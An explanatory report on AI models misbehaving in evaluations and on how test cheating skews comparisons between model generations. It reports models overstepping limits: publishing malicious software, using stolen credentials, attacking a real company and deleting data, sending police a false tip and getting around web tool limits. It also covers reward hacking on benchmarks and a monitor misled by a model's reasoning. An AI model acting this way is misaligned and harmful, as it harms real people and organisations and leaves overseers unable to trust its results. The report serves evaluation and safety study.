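Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own records, each involving a different Claude model in a hacking test built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

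Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind about Mythos 5. When testers reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic's earlier tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, partly because none had combined signs of a real system with a task that had no permitted solution.

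In a separate incident at AISI, the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases from its tests and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes models running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents.

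A test can cause harm even if it doesn't involve hacking. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model did roughly what it was asked to do, so much of the fault lies in the test's design, which let it submit forms on live websites.

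Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company had already added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

The four incidents during hacking tests contributed to Anthropic's decision in September to raise its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low. The October report came too late to influence this decision. Anthropic did not raise the rating further because it saw the incidents as worse examples of known problems rather than a new kind of misbehaviour. The models had pursued their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

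### How these problems bias comparisons between generations

METR's results suggest that cheating can inflate some models' scores more than others', which could make their ranking wrong. GPT-5.4's time horizon was 5.7 hours with cheats counted as failures, according to the news site gentic.news, and about 13 hours with cheats counted as successes. Sol's estimate rose from 11.3 hours to over 270. Sol therefore looks about twice as capable as GPT-5.4 under the first rule and more than 20 times as capable under the second. The larger ratio is unreliable because METR's tasks can't measure horizons that long, but the choice of rule clearly affects Sol's estimate more than GPT-5.4's.

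NIST warned that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, but training can also reduce cheating, so newer models don't always cheat more. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so they could behave differently on real systems.

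A model that cheats less than its predecessor can score lower even if it is better at hacking. Suppose the predecessor passes 50% of hacking tasks but cheats on 30% of those passes, while the successor passes 45% and cheats on 2% of those. The raw score falls by 5 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved without cheating rises from 35% to about 44%. A company that looked only at raw scores might give the more capable model weaker safeguards.

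If later models are caught misbehaving less often in tests, they may have improved, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse problems. A monitor can also fail without any sign that the model meant to deceive it, as happened with Mythos 5. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the transcript of the incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real systems were at risk.

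The fixes can distort comparisons too. A model tested offline can't look up solutions that its predecessor may have found on the web, and a classifier that ends a task after an escape attempt leaves the model no chance to finish it honestly. Testing a new model as a team of agents and its predecessor as a single agent could also distort the comparison, because it could change the cheating rate as well as the amount of work the model can do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated when working alone.

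Rerunning the predecessor under the new conditions would remove most of these differences. Publishing each score with and without the cheated runs, as METR did for Sol, would show readers how much of the difference depends on the scoring rule.
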